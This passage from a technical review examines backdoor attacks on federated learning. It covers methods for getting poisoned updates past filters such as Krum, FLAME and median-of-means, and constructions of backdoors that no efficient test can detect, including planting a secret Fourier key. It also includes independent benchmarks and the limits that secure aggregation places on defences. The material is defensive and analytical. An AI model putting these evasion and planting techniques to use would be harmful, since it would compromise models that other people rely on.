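| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | over 99.9% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | over 99.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 98.7% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | over 99.9% |
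| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | 99.3% |

To beat norm clipping, the attacker scales its update to the largest norm the server allows. Against Krum, it searches the line between the average honest update and the malicious update it would like to send, looking for the point nearest the malicious end that Krum still selects. Halving the search interval up to ten times locates this point to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

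An update near the honest average can get the best Krum score, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues. If honest clients' deviations from that average are independent, the attacker's update can be about as far from it as a typical honest client's and still be selected, so one malicious client is enough.

Median-of-means randomly divides the clients into groups, averages each group's updates, and takes the median of those averages for every weight. Suppose five groups have averages of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for some weight, so the median is 0. If enormous positive updates land in the groups with −2 and −1, the median becomes 2. The median never becomes enormous, but small shifts like this across millions of weights add up to a backdoor. The attack also shows that large deviations don't always fail, because the attacker can make its updates as large as it likes.

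Against FLAME, the attacker trains with two penalties, one for updates that point away from the accepted cluster and one for updates shorter than the maximum length FLAME permits. Against Multi-Metrics, the attacker lowers its own suspicion scores and raises those of honest clients, which is possible because each client's score depends on its distance from all the others.

A real client doesn't normally see other clients' updates, so these results are weak evidence of how many malicious clients an ordinary attacker would need. They do show that any security these defences provide depends on limits to what the attacker knows. An attacker can easily approximate some of the missing knowledge. When clients have similar data, for example, it can estimate the honest average by training on its own clean data, as Baruch and colleagues did.

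The researchers designed attacks on 13 defences but tested them on only seven. The other six include four recent filters: AlignIns; MARS, which looks for neurons with unusual backdoor activity; MASA, which compares how clients' models behave when the server makes them unlearn the main task; and BART-FL, which clusters compressed updates. The researchers expect the attacks on these four to work because the filters rely on similar principles to Krum and Multi-Metrics.

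That expectation needs testing, especially for AlignIns. The proposed attack trains the largest weight changes on clean data, so that their signs resemble those of benign updates, and hides the backdoor in the smaller changes. But its formula pushes the update's direction score towards one extreme, and AlignIns rejects scores far from the median on either side. The attacker would probably have to aim for a score near the median.

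Fenaux and colleagues list no frequency-based defence among their targets. An attack on FreqFed could resemble the one on FLAME, since both defences cluster clients by cosine distance. The attacker could compute that distance from low-frequency coefficients, and would have fewer obstacles because FreqFed doesn't clip updates or add noise. Such an attack remains untested, and the only adaptive tests of FreqFed described here are those by its developers.

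### Adding fine-tuning to a filter

The team's own defence combines an existing filter or influence limit with fine-tuning on clean data. They adapted super-fine-tuning, which starts with a very high learning rate to dislodge the backdoor. This method often destroyed the weights of federated models, so they capped the size of the gradients.

Three combinations withstood every attack tried, even when eight of the 20 clients were malicious. The table gives the fully informed attacker's success rates against them.

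| Filter combined with fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, dissimilar data | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.7% | 12.6% | 21.8% |
| Krum | 26.9% | 19.9% | 11.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.5% | 37.9% | 37.1% |

A rate of 35% is a large improvement on the same filters without fine-tuning, but the backdoor remains. Older attacks that did not adapt to the defence mostly scored 3% to 4% against these combinations, so ordinary classification errors can't explain the 35%. If the trigger worked independently on each picture, an attacker with three pictures would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, which would be a serious weakness in a system that unlocks a door.

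Fine-tuning helped the other defences less. Four malicious clients broke norm clipping with fine-tuning, and two broke median-of-means with fine-tuning, the same number as without it. The failure of norm clipping matters for systems with secure aggregation. A server in such a system can't normally use Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, but it can still limit the length of updates by having clients prove cryptographically that they obeyed the limit.

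With eight malicious clients on CIFAR-10, adding fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy for two of the three successful combinations, from 80.1% to 74.9% for FLAME and from 79.9% to 76.0% for Krum. It raised accuracy slightly for Multi-Metrics.

Fenaux and colleagues take these results as support for their conjecture that a pair of defences can close the gap. But the tests may not have used the strongest possible attacker. The researchers reused the attacks they had designed for the filters, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with fine-tuning, because both require the largest deviation the filter will accept.

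This is wrong because the direction of the malicious change matters as well as its length. Suppose fine-tuning removes 90% of any change to the first weight and leaves the third weight alone. A malicious change of 2 in the first weight shrinks to 0.2, while a change of 1 in the third stays at 1. An attacker who simulated the fine-tuning could look for changes that survive it, even if they were shorter. The experiments include no attacker who optimises against the filter and the fine-tuning together.

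The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. In the main tests it had 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, slightly fewer than an average client. More data hardly helped. The researchers suggest using public data, a trusted client's data or contributions from volunteers. This is plausible for photographs of common objects but less so for private messages or rare diseases. The clean data may also contain no examples that would correct a backdoor triggered by unusual natural images, such as the Southwest Airlines planes missing from CIFAR-10. The researchers do not report testing this kind of backdoor.

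### Backdoors and adversarial examples

*Attack of the Tails*, which describes the Southwest Airlines backdoor, also proves general results about backdoors. Its main theorem connects them with adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool even an unpoisoned model.

Suppose small alterations would make a model misclassify a set of images. The attacker wants the model to misclassify the unaltered images as well. It can look for new weights in one layer that meet two conditions. The layer must respond to each unaltered target image as the old layer responded to the altered version, and it must respond to all ordinary images as before. The later layers then do the rest. The conditions are linear equations, and when they have a solution, the smallest change to the weights satisfies

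$$\lVert W - W'\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest alteration needed, $N$ is the number of target images, and $\rho$ measures how distinct all the images are from each other when they reach that layer. With alterations of at most 0.1, 100 target images and $\rho = 2$, a change of length 0.5 is enough.

The proof requires the images' representations at that layer to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many inputs as there are images. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, it would need more than 50,000 inputs. The theorem therefore shows that backdoors are unavoidable in very wide networks that have to preserve their behaviour on relatively few examples, but not whether they are unavoidable in smaller networks.

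A second bound helps explain why unusual images make good targets. If the layer's response to a target image has to change by 1 unit, and the nearest ordinary image is 0.1 away at that layer, the weights must change by at least 10. If the nearest ordinary image is 5 away, the minimum falls to 0.2, so the attacker can use a smaller update when the target looks unlike anything in the ordinary data.

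Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, a problem researchers had long failed to solve. This follows if a defence must ensure that no backdoored weights exist near the current ones. But a server only needs to keep clients from moving the model to those weights, and the theorem does not establish whether the updates needed to reach them would resemble honest ones.

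### Searching a finished model

The same paper includes two results about detecting a backdoor once it is in the model. The first is that checking whether a network agrees with the correct labelling on every possible input is NP-hard. This means no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, one has to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or". Wang and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Part of the network computes a value $f_i$ for each of the $m$ clauses, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The output is

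$$f = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i - m + 1\Big)$$

Suppose a network outputs 1 if its input satisfies every clause of a 3-SAT formula and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is always 0, this network has a "backdoor" exactly when some input satisfies the formula. A method that could always find such backdoors would therefore solve 3-SAT.

This obstacle is weaker than it sounds because it concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, which may look nothing like trained ones. It also counts every classification error as a backdoor, including the ordinary mistakes of an imperfect classifier. A useful detector only needs to find the backdoors that attackers plant.

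The other result concerns searches that follow a model's gradients. If the backdoor responds only in a tiny part of the input space and the network is flat everywhere else, a search that starts at a random point has no gradient to follow. In the paper's example, each input is $n$ numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the backdoor responds when their average is at least 1/2. Wang and colleagues describe this region as exponentially small, but it contains half of all inputs, because 1/2 is the expected average.

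Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument. A standard inequality then limits the probability of hitting the region to $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than one in $10^{54}$ for 1,000 numbers, so a random search would almost certainly miss it. However, the two networks in this example differ in a single constant, which anyone comparing their weights would see. The result therefore limits defenders who probe a model with inputs rather than a server that inspects updates, because the server reads the weights.

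### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger limit for a different situation. A customer pays a company to train a model, and the company secretly plants a backdoor. The researchers ask whether the customer can distinguish that model from an honestly trained one.

Their simplest construction works for any classifier if the customer can only run the model. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who found an input on which the backdoored model and the original differed would have forged a signature. But a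 customer who can read the weights might notice the checker.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many random cosine waves and trains only the final step. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

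The company draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, then trains only the $w_i$. An honest company draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one chooses a secret vector $k$, the key, and then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a half-integer such as 2.5 or −0.5.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $k$ to the input. This shifts every cosine term by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, $\cos(2\pi\times 0.1)$ is 0.81, and after a shift of 3.5 turns, $\cos(2\pi\times 3.6)$ is −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer, except possibly for inputs very close to the decision boundary.

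The altered $g_i$ look like ordinary random vectors except along the direction of $k$, where they gather in thin, evenly spaced layers, so their distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test for these layers would also solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. If that belief is correct, no efficient test of the finished weights can work, including any that starts with a DCT, which is itself efficient to compute.

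The attacker adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the vector and use the backdoor too.

### A working version

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this construction with ordinary scientific software. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 cosine waves, and the key changed ten of the inputs. Clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a model without a backdoor. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the predictions, and this rate rose above 99% after the researchers moved $g_i \cdot k$ closer to half-integers.

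A random false key reversed about 49% of predictions. The true key clearly has a special effect, but almost any change of this kind to the input disrupts the classifier enough to make its answer close to random.

Six statistical comparisons found no significant difference between the clean and backdoored models. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the tests measure general properties of the weights and predictions and do not search for a hidden direction. To check whether the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no difference. That shows the tests don't easily produce false positives, but not that they would detect a backdoor. Running them on a model with a backdoor known to be detectable would have been a better check.

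The researchers acknowledge that their models may be too small for the cryptographic argument to apply, just as small numbers are easy to factor even though factoring is hard in general. The experiment shows that the mechanism works and is easy to program, but the claim of undetectability still depends on the proof.

### One malicious client among many

The company in these proofs controls all of training, including the random starting values. A malicious client in federated learning receives an existing model and can only propose changes to it. The server therefore has the model from before the change, which the customer in the proofs does not have.

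The model built by Collins and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose a server sends out an honest version of it, and a malicious client wants to install the Fourier backdoor. The cheapest way is to add a small multiple of the key to each $g_i$, just enough to bring $g_i \cdot k$ to the nearest half-integer:

$$g_i' = g_i + \frac{r_i}{\lVert k\rVert^2}\,k, \qquad |r_i| \le \tfrac12$$

The key in that model has a length of about 6.3, so the total change to all 1,200 vectors has a length of about 1.6, or 0.6% of their combined length of about 277. That change would be enough, and the finished weights would look almost like the pancakes in the proof.

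But the update would reveal the attack. Every $g_i$ changes by a multiple of the same vector, so a server that subtracts the old weights from the new ones can read off the secret key. The attacker could add noise to disguise this pattern, but any change to the $g_i$ is suspicious because honest clients train only the $w_i$. The change would be visible even under secure aggregation, since honest clients contribute nothing to that part of the sum. If the server averaged ten updates, the attacker would also have to multiply its change by ten to offset the averaging.

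In most networks, clients train all the layers, so a malicious client could hide its change among honest ones. Earlier experiments show this can work well. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove nothing about updates, so their theorem doesn't imply that a malicious client can always make its update indistinguishable from an honest one.

The theorem applies much more directly to whoever supplies the starting model. Suppose a dishonest operator chooses the $g_i$ and honest clients then train the $w_i$ together. Adding the key to an input still flips the sign of every cosine, so the backdoor works for any $w_i$ the clients learn, except on inputs near the decision boundary. Because every update is honest, inspecting the updates would not reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive if later training also changed the $g_i$.

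*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this danger to a large class of deep networks. The distributions of its clean and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a defender who sees only the finished weights. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, whereas a usual trigger changes the answer to a given input. It requires a malicious trainer, so it raises the same concern about starting models and has the same limited relevance to a single client.

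Defenders can sometimes disable a backdoor they can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, so that a small trigger has little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the trigger, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Too much noise also makes the model less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that an operator can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without finding it. Their methods only query the model and depend on regularities in the correct answers. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function $f$, then $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. The operator can pick $r$ at random and query the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and neither input is likely to contain the attacker's trigger. The correct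 labels for photographs follow no such simple rule, so for image classifiers a server still has to rely on methods without a guarantee, such as fine-tuning.

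## Independent re-tests and audits of published claims

Most success rates in this field come from researchers testing their own attack or defence. A few teams have run other people's methods under common conditions, or checked the comparisons behind published claims. These teams can also have a stake in the results. *BackFed* shares three of its four authors with the paper on IBA, the attack that does best in its benchmark, and the team that re-tested FreqFed was proposing a rival defence.

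### BackFed's common conditions

BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. For their main image experiment, Dao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching 74% accuracy. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round. The team then switched on the defence and trained for about 300 more rounds so that the model could adjust to it. For another 300 rounds, ten malicious clients poisoned their data whenever the server picked them.

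The table covers defences that try to filter out individual clients. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates the filter caught, then the attack success rate. BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless backdoor before each round, then looks for returned models in which that backdoor is still active.

| Defence | Fixed pixel pattern | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 58.2% | –, 96.9% | –, 100% |
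| Multi-Krum | 83.0%, 12.2% | 84.5%, 60.5% | 81.8%, 100% |
| DeepSight | 10.4%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 96.9% | 1.2%, 100% |
| FLAME | 11.5%, 84.2% | 10.3%, 99.6% | 11.1%, 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6%, 81.6% | 93.5%, 17.2% | 99.3%, 100% |

Multi-Krum looks best, but Dao's team told it how many attackers were in each round, which a real server would not know.

FLAME did worse than rejecting clients at random. Only 4.1% of the updates it flagged under the fixed-pattern attack were malicious. A round with at least one attacker averages about 1.5 malicious clients and 8.5 honest ones, so FLAME must have rejected roughly 47% of the honest updates but only 11.5% of the malicious ones. This would explain why the attack was more effective against FLAME than against plain averaging.

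BackdoorIndicator's high catch rates are misleading because it also flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without attackers. A filter that rejects nearly every update will catch most malicious ones, but any that get through have few honest updates to dilute them.

IBA succeeded every time even though Multi-Krum caught 82% of its updates. About 300 malicious updates reach the server during the attack, so roughly 55 would have got through. The attack hardly depended on them, because the trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, and to that extent IBA relies on adversarial examples.

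Dao and colleagues write that optimised triggers reduce every filter's detection to near-random or ineffective levels. Their results contradict this for Multi-Krum, which caught A3FL and IBA about as often as it caught the fixed pattern. The optimised triggers did better because each accepted update had more effect, as in the A3FL paper's test with Krum.

The best filter was different on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each of 3,550 writers is a client. Against the fixed pattern, DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates there, FLAME 69.4% and Multi-Krum 26.3%.

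The benchmark also measured how defences affect accuracy when there is no attack. Robust learning rate, which had kept average success rates low for both fast and slow attacks, produced a model with 27.9% accuracy when the team trained it from scratch. Plain averaging reached 74.8%, and FoolsGold reached 10.2%.

### Errors in published code

While reimplementing the attacks, Dao's team found mistakes in the original code. Most of the attacks added the trigger after normalisation, the step that rescales an image's pixel values before the network sees them. An attacker can alter only the image given to a finished model, so the trigger should be added before normalisation.

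A3FL's code limits the values of triggered images to between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues say the limits should be 0 and 1, and that the attack became much weaker when they corrected them. If they are right, the original experiments used triggers that no real image could contain. The criticism holds only if A3FL's code does no more than scale pixels to between 0 and 1. If it also subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, as is common, CIFAR-10 images have values between roughly −2 and 2. A3FL still reached 96.9% in BackFed without a defence, so its main claim does not depend on the disputed limits.

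The error that weakened DeepSight in 3DFed's code was a miscalculation of the distances between clusters of clients.

Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so a model could score well by memorising those examples. It also tested only whether the model would mislabel images of one class as one other class, while most studies try to make it assign the target label to images of every class.

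BackFed may contain errors too. It warns that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings and that poorly chosen ones could make it reject honest clients. FLAME's very poor result in BackFed's table could therefore reflect a flaw in the method, in BackFed's implementation of it, or in both.

### FreqFed against split triggers

BackFed's results include no defence that transforms updates into frequencies. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one such defence, FreqFed, which clusters clients by the low frequencies of their weights, alongside several gradient-space defences. They were proposing an alternative that doesn't try to detect attackers. Before each round, their server trains the model on unrelated images with random labels, which is meant to occupy the little-used weights that a backdoor would otherwise use.

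The experiments simulated 100 clients, with ten in each round. The attack began at round 430, while the model was still improving, and usually lasted 600 rounds. In the split-trigger test, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious. FreqFed at first detected more than 90% of the poisoned updates, yet by round 600 the attack success rate had reached about 40%. Detection later fell below 80%, and the attack success rate ended at 92.0%, compared with 96.8% when the server only clipped updates.

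FreqFed had reported 0.4% for the same type of attack. The two results are hard to compare because the FreqFed paper does not say whether the clients with pieces of the trigger took part in every round. Dai and colleagues also do not describe how they filled in the details that FreqFed's published algorithm leaves open, such as how to arrange the weights in a grid.

FreqFed's performance varied across their other tests. The table gives final attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The natural trigger is a striped wall behind a car, and the blended trigger is a faint image or noise pattern mixed into the whole picture.

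| Attack | Clipping only | FreqFed | FLAME | FoolsGold | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Neurotoxin client, natural trigger, ResNet-18 | 64.4% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 14.9% |
| The same on ResNet-34 | 68.2% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 0.2% |
| Two Neurotoxin clients, blended trigger | 87.1% | 50.9% | 91.8% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Four Neurotoxin clients, blended trigger | 89.0% | 12.9% | 88.3% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
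| Four clients, split trigger | 96.8% | 92.0% | 99.1% | 10.4% | 29.6% |

FreqFed stopped the natural trigger completely on a deeper network but made it slightly more successful on a shallower one, though the attack on the deeper network lasted 400 rounds instead of 600. FreqFed also worked better against four Neurotoxin clients than against two, perhaps because more attackers formed a more distinct group. FoolsGold, which looks for clients that resemble each other, benefited from colluding clients in the same way and did better than TrojanDam against the split trigger.

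Dai's team had an interest in showing that detection fails, but they published several results in which an older defence matched or beat their own, which makes the comparison more credible. The comparison still relies on a single team's version of FreqFed, and a test by people with no competing defence would be better evidence.

### How a few missed updates add up

A detection rate of 90% sounds high, but it applies to each update, and a patient attacker sends many. With four malicious clients in every round, a server that catches 90% of their updates misses

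$$4 \times (1-0.9) = 0.4$$

updates per round on average. Over 600 rounds that comes to 240. Round 600 in the split-trigger test was only 170 rounds into the attack, so about 68 poisoned updates would have entered the model by then.

Honest training works against this build-up. Suppose each missed update adds one unit to the backdoor's strength $s$, and honest clients erase a fraction $r$ of it per round. With $\ell$ missed updates per round,

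$$s_{t+1} = (1-r)\,s_t + \ell$$

and the strength levels off at $\ell / r$. If $r$ is 1%, a server that misses 0.4 updates per round ends up with a backdoor of 40 units, however long the attack lasts. If the detection rate falls to 80%, the limit doubles to 80 units. Whether 40 units is enough to make the trigger work depends on the attack, so the detection rate alone can't tell an operator whether the model is safe.

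The detection rate can also fall because the server has already missed some malicious updates. Once the global model contains part of the backdoor, a malicious client has less to change, so its update looks more like an honest one. Dai and colleagues give this explanation for FreqFed's decline. A defence tested for only 100 rounds could look successful because the test ended before the decline began.

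### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

A 2020 paper by Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which made split triggers a standard test for defences. For images, the trigger is four short bars near the corner of the picture. Four malicious clients each train on one bar, and the attacker later uses all four bars together. The paper reported that this worked better, lasted longer and was harder to detect than having a single client train on the complete trigger.

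That comparison changes both the trigger and the number of attackers. In a November 2026 audit, Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by cooperating clients and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete trigger. The 19 include the study of FTDBA, the fractal version of the attack.

The auditors then ran the missing comparison in 875 paired training runs, in which all versions of an attack used the same clients, data and random selections. The table shows average success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and no defence. The server picked clients at random, and the attack lasted 200 rounds.

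| Attackers | When the attack ended | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, with the complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, with one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Adding attackers raised the success rate in every setting where the auditors measured it, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When the split and unsplit triggers were tuned equally well, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

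Lian's team also recreated the original paper's faster attack, in which clients scale up their updates and send them one after another. A hundred rounds later, the attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher for four clients with pieces of the trigger than for one client that attacked once, which matches the published claim. But for four clients with the complete trigger, it was 22.8 points higher. A single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete trigger.

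Splitting the trigger can help the attack if the pieces are far apart. When the auditors moved the four bars to the corners of the image, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead of the complete one after 100 honest rounds. Most studies place the bars close together, so they test defences against a weaker form of the attack.

Tests of defences may also miss backdoors that respond to a single piece of the trigger. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A split attack thus plants several smaller backdoors, and a defence could in principle disable the combination while leaving a piece active. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used the attack as a test, including those on FreqFed, FLAME and AlignIns, and found that none had tested the pieces separately.

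### Whether splitting hides the updates

The claim about stealth matters most for a server that inspects updates. Lian and colleagues ran three filters and a combination of clipping and noise against both kinds of trigger. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the complete trigger first and the split trigger second:

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2%, 3.6% | 9.4%, 3.0% |
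| FLAME | 21.8%, 16.6% | 27.7%, 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 63.5%, 58.2% | 20.6%, 6.6% |
| Clipping and noise | 100%, 100% | 71.5%, 60.7% |

The filters accepted split-trigger updates slightly less often than the others, so splitting the trigger did not help the updates get past them. FLTrust accepted most malicious updates but still limited the attack, because it can give an accepted update little weight.

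These runs used the closely spaced bars, so they don't show whether the more durable corner version would pass the filters. The corner version survived better when the server tried to repair the finished model with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. After the repair, it succeeded 58.4% of the time when split and 35.4% when complete. The auditors did not test FreqFed or any other frequency-based filter.

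Their first set of CIFAR-10 defence runs was faulty because the program treated the running averages kept by the network's normalisation layers as ordinary weights, and FLAME's runs with ResNet-18 crashed within eight rounds. The correction changed one of the main results, raising the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to about 60%. Most papers never mention how they handle these averages.

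The audit also used only five random seeds per setting, and the auditors added the corner tests after seeing the main results. But they published the raw results and listed their deviations from the plan, so others can check how much these choices mattered.

### Other benchmarks

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLPoison, a program that runs 15 attacks and 17 defences. The attacks include both backdoors and attempts to ruin the whole model. Researchers usually test defences against only one of these, although a server has to withstand both. FLPoison also compares training procedures. In some, a client sends the gradient of a single batch instead of a sum of many steps, so the same filter may receive quite different updates. *BackDFL* (2026) extends this kind of testing to networks without a central server, and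 its attacks include A3FL, IBA and split triggers.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defence papers from leading venues and found that about 30% used only MNIST and 40% used simplistic attacks. Khan and colleagues consider MNIST naturally robust, so a weak defence can look strong on it. Their re-tests covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, but the audit of split triggers shows a similar pattern for backdoors. With clipping and noise, the complete trigger's success rate was 0.4% on MNIST but 71.5% on CIFAR-10. One reason is that the server could add ten times as much noise on MNIST before clean accuracy suffered.

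### Why the headline numbers disagree

Three of these teams tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 100 clients, ten per round, but their results differ by more than 60 percentage points.

| | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Small patch | Four bars, complete | Blended |
| Malicious clients | 10 of 100, picked at random | 4 of 100, picked at random | One in every round |
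| Malicious updates expected | 300 | 80 | 600 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 74% | 83% | 78% |
| Dirichlet parameter α | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| When they measured success | Average of last 30 rounds | Last round of the attack | Average of last 20 rounds |
| Success without FLAME | 58.2% | 87.0% | 78.7% |
| Success with FLAME | 84.2% | 27.7% | 89.0% |

The number of malicious updates explains part of this. In Lian's study, attackers sent about 80 and FLAME accepted roughly 17. In Dao's, they sent about 300 and FLAME accepted about 265. In both studies, the attackers could be called a small minority of the clients.

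However, when there was no defence, Lian's attackers did better than Dao's, despite sending far fewer updates. They trained for six passes over their data in each round, while honest clients trained for two. The longer training probably made each update more effective but also easier for FLAME to spot. For the rules that have a server setting for how much of each averaged update to apply, Dao's team also set it to a tenth, which would slow down any backdoor.

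When Dai and colleagues trained the malicious client more aggressively, raising its learning rate from 0.025 to 0.04 with α at 0.9, the attack's success against FLAME fell from 88.8% to 12.3%. A defender who happened to choose the higher rate would correctly report that FLAME worked in that experiment, even though an attacker could defeat it by tuning the rate.

The attack's success rate didn't rise or fall steadily with heterogeneity in those tests. At the higher learning rate, the attack succeeded against FLAME 12.3% of the time when α was 0.9, 92.8% when it was 0.5 and 13.5% when it was 0.2. FLAME's clustering seems to switch abruptly between catching the attacker and missing it, so results at one or two values of α are a poor guide to results at the values in between.

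Participation matters most for split triggers. In BackFed, the split trigger succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST without a defence, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the fixed pattern. Dao and colleagues attribute the lower rates to random selection, because the original attack assumed that all the attackers took part together. Lian's data support this only partly. When attackers joined every round, the split trigger's success on a small network rose from 41% to 78% on pictures of clothing, but only from 36% to 42% on MNIST. With six training passes instead of two, the split trigger matched the complete trigger on both datasets, so BackFed's attackers may have trained too little on each piece.

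The starting model can favour either the attacker or the defender. Early in training, honest updates are large and quickly overwrite a backdoor, but some detectors also work badly then. Dai's team chose round 430 partly because earlier research had found this stage difficult for existing defences. BackdoorIndicator, which two members of that team invented, kept clean accuracy near 90% in the team's experiments but flagged nearly every honest client in BackFed. The two teams started from different models, but differences in their code may also have contributed to such a large gap.

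Finally, the same run can produce very different success rates depending on how they are summarized. Against FoolsGold in BackFed, a backdoor triggered by unusual natural images had an average success rate of 14.5% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but had peaked at 92.3%, so a defender could quote the lower figure and an attacker the higher one. The peak is more relevant to an operator who might deploy the model after any round.

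## What is known from deployed systems

In nearly all the experiments so far, the server could read every client's update. Companies that run federated learning on people's phones have spent years trying to prevent this, because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. Their privacy protections therefore conflict with most backdoor defences.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's update with secret random numbers called masks, so the server sees only the sum of the updates. In its classic form, every pair of clients agrees on a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum.

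Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 7, 12 and 5 for one weight. All arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 102 becomes 2. A and B share the mask 60, A and C share 35, and B and C share 81.

| Client | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +60, +35 | 2 |
| B | 12 | −60, +81 | 33 |
| C | 5 | −35, −81 | 89 |

The numbers sent add up to 124, which wraps round to 24, the sum of the true values. Each number could be anything from 0 to 99, so the server can't work out a client's true value from the number it sent. If C is malicious and uses 45 instead of 5, it sends 29 and the total becomes 64. The server can't tell whether one client contributed 45 or all three contributed about 21.

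A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates can't compute the distances, signs or low frequencies that Krum, AlignIns and FreqFed need. Applying a DCT to the sum would give only the sum of the clients' coefficients. The server can't enforce norm clipping either, because it can't check whether a client has obeyed the limit. It can still add noise to the sum, test the combined model, or fine-tune that model if it has clean data.

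When phones drop out midway, their masks no longer cancel. According to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, which limited the protocols' use. The new protocol needs only one message from each phone that contributes data, though small committees of phones help to unlock the total.

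### Inspection inside secure hardware

An operator could inspect updates without letting its own staff see them by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields data from the rest of the machine and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. In the system that Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) designed at Google, phones encrypt what they send, and a service inside such an environment releases the keys only to programs that the phones have approved. An approved program could in principle run FLAME or FreqFed on the individual updates and release only the filtered average. The paper's detailed example is a much simpler program that limits each phone's contribution to a set of counts and adds noise.

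Secure hardware slows work that involves moving a lot of data, and in 2024 few of the graphics chips used for machine learning supported it. It can also leak information through timing or patterns of memory use. Phones can verify a program most easily if its code is public, but publishing a backdoor filter's code would let attackers study it.

Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find new leaks in this hardware. Google's newest system for collecting usage statistics therefore combines the hardware with secure aggregation, which keeps individual contributions unreadable even inside the hardware's protected area. This improves privacy but also prevents filters from inspecting those contributions. The system does not train models, but a similar design for training would rule out FLAME and FreqFed.

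### Inspection by two servers

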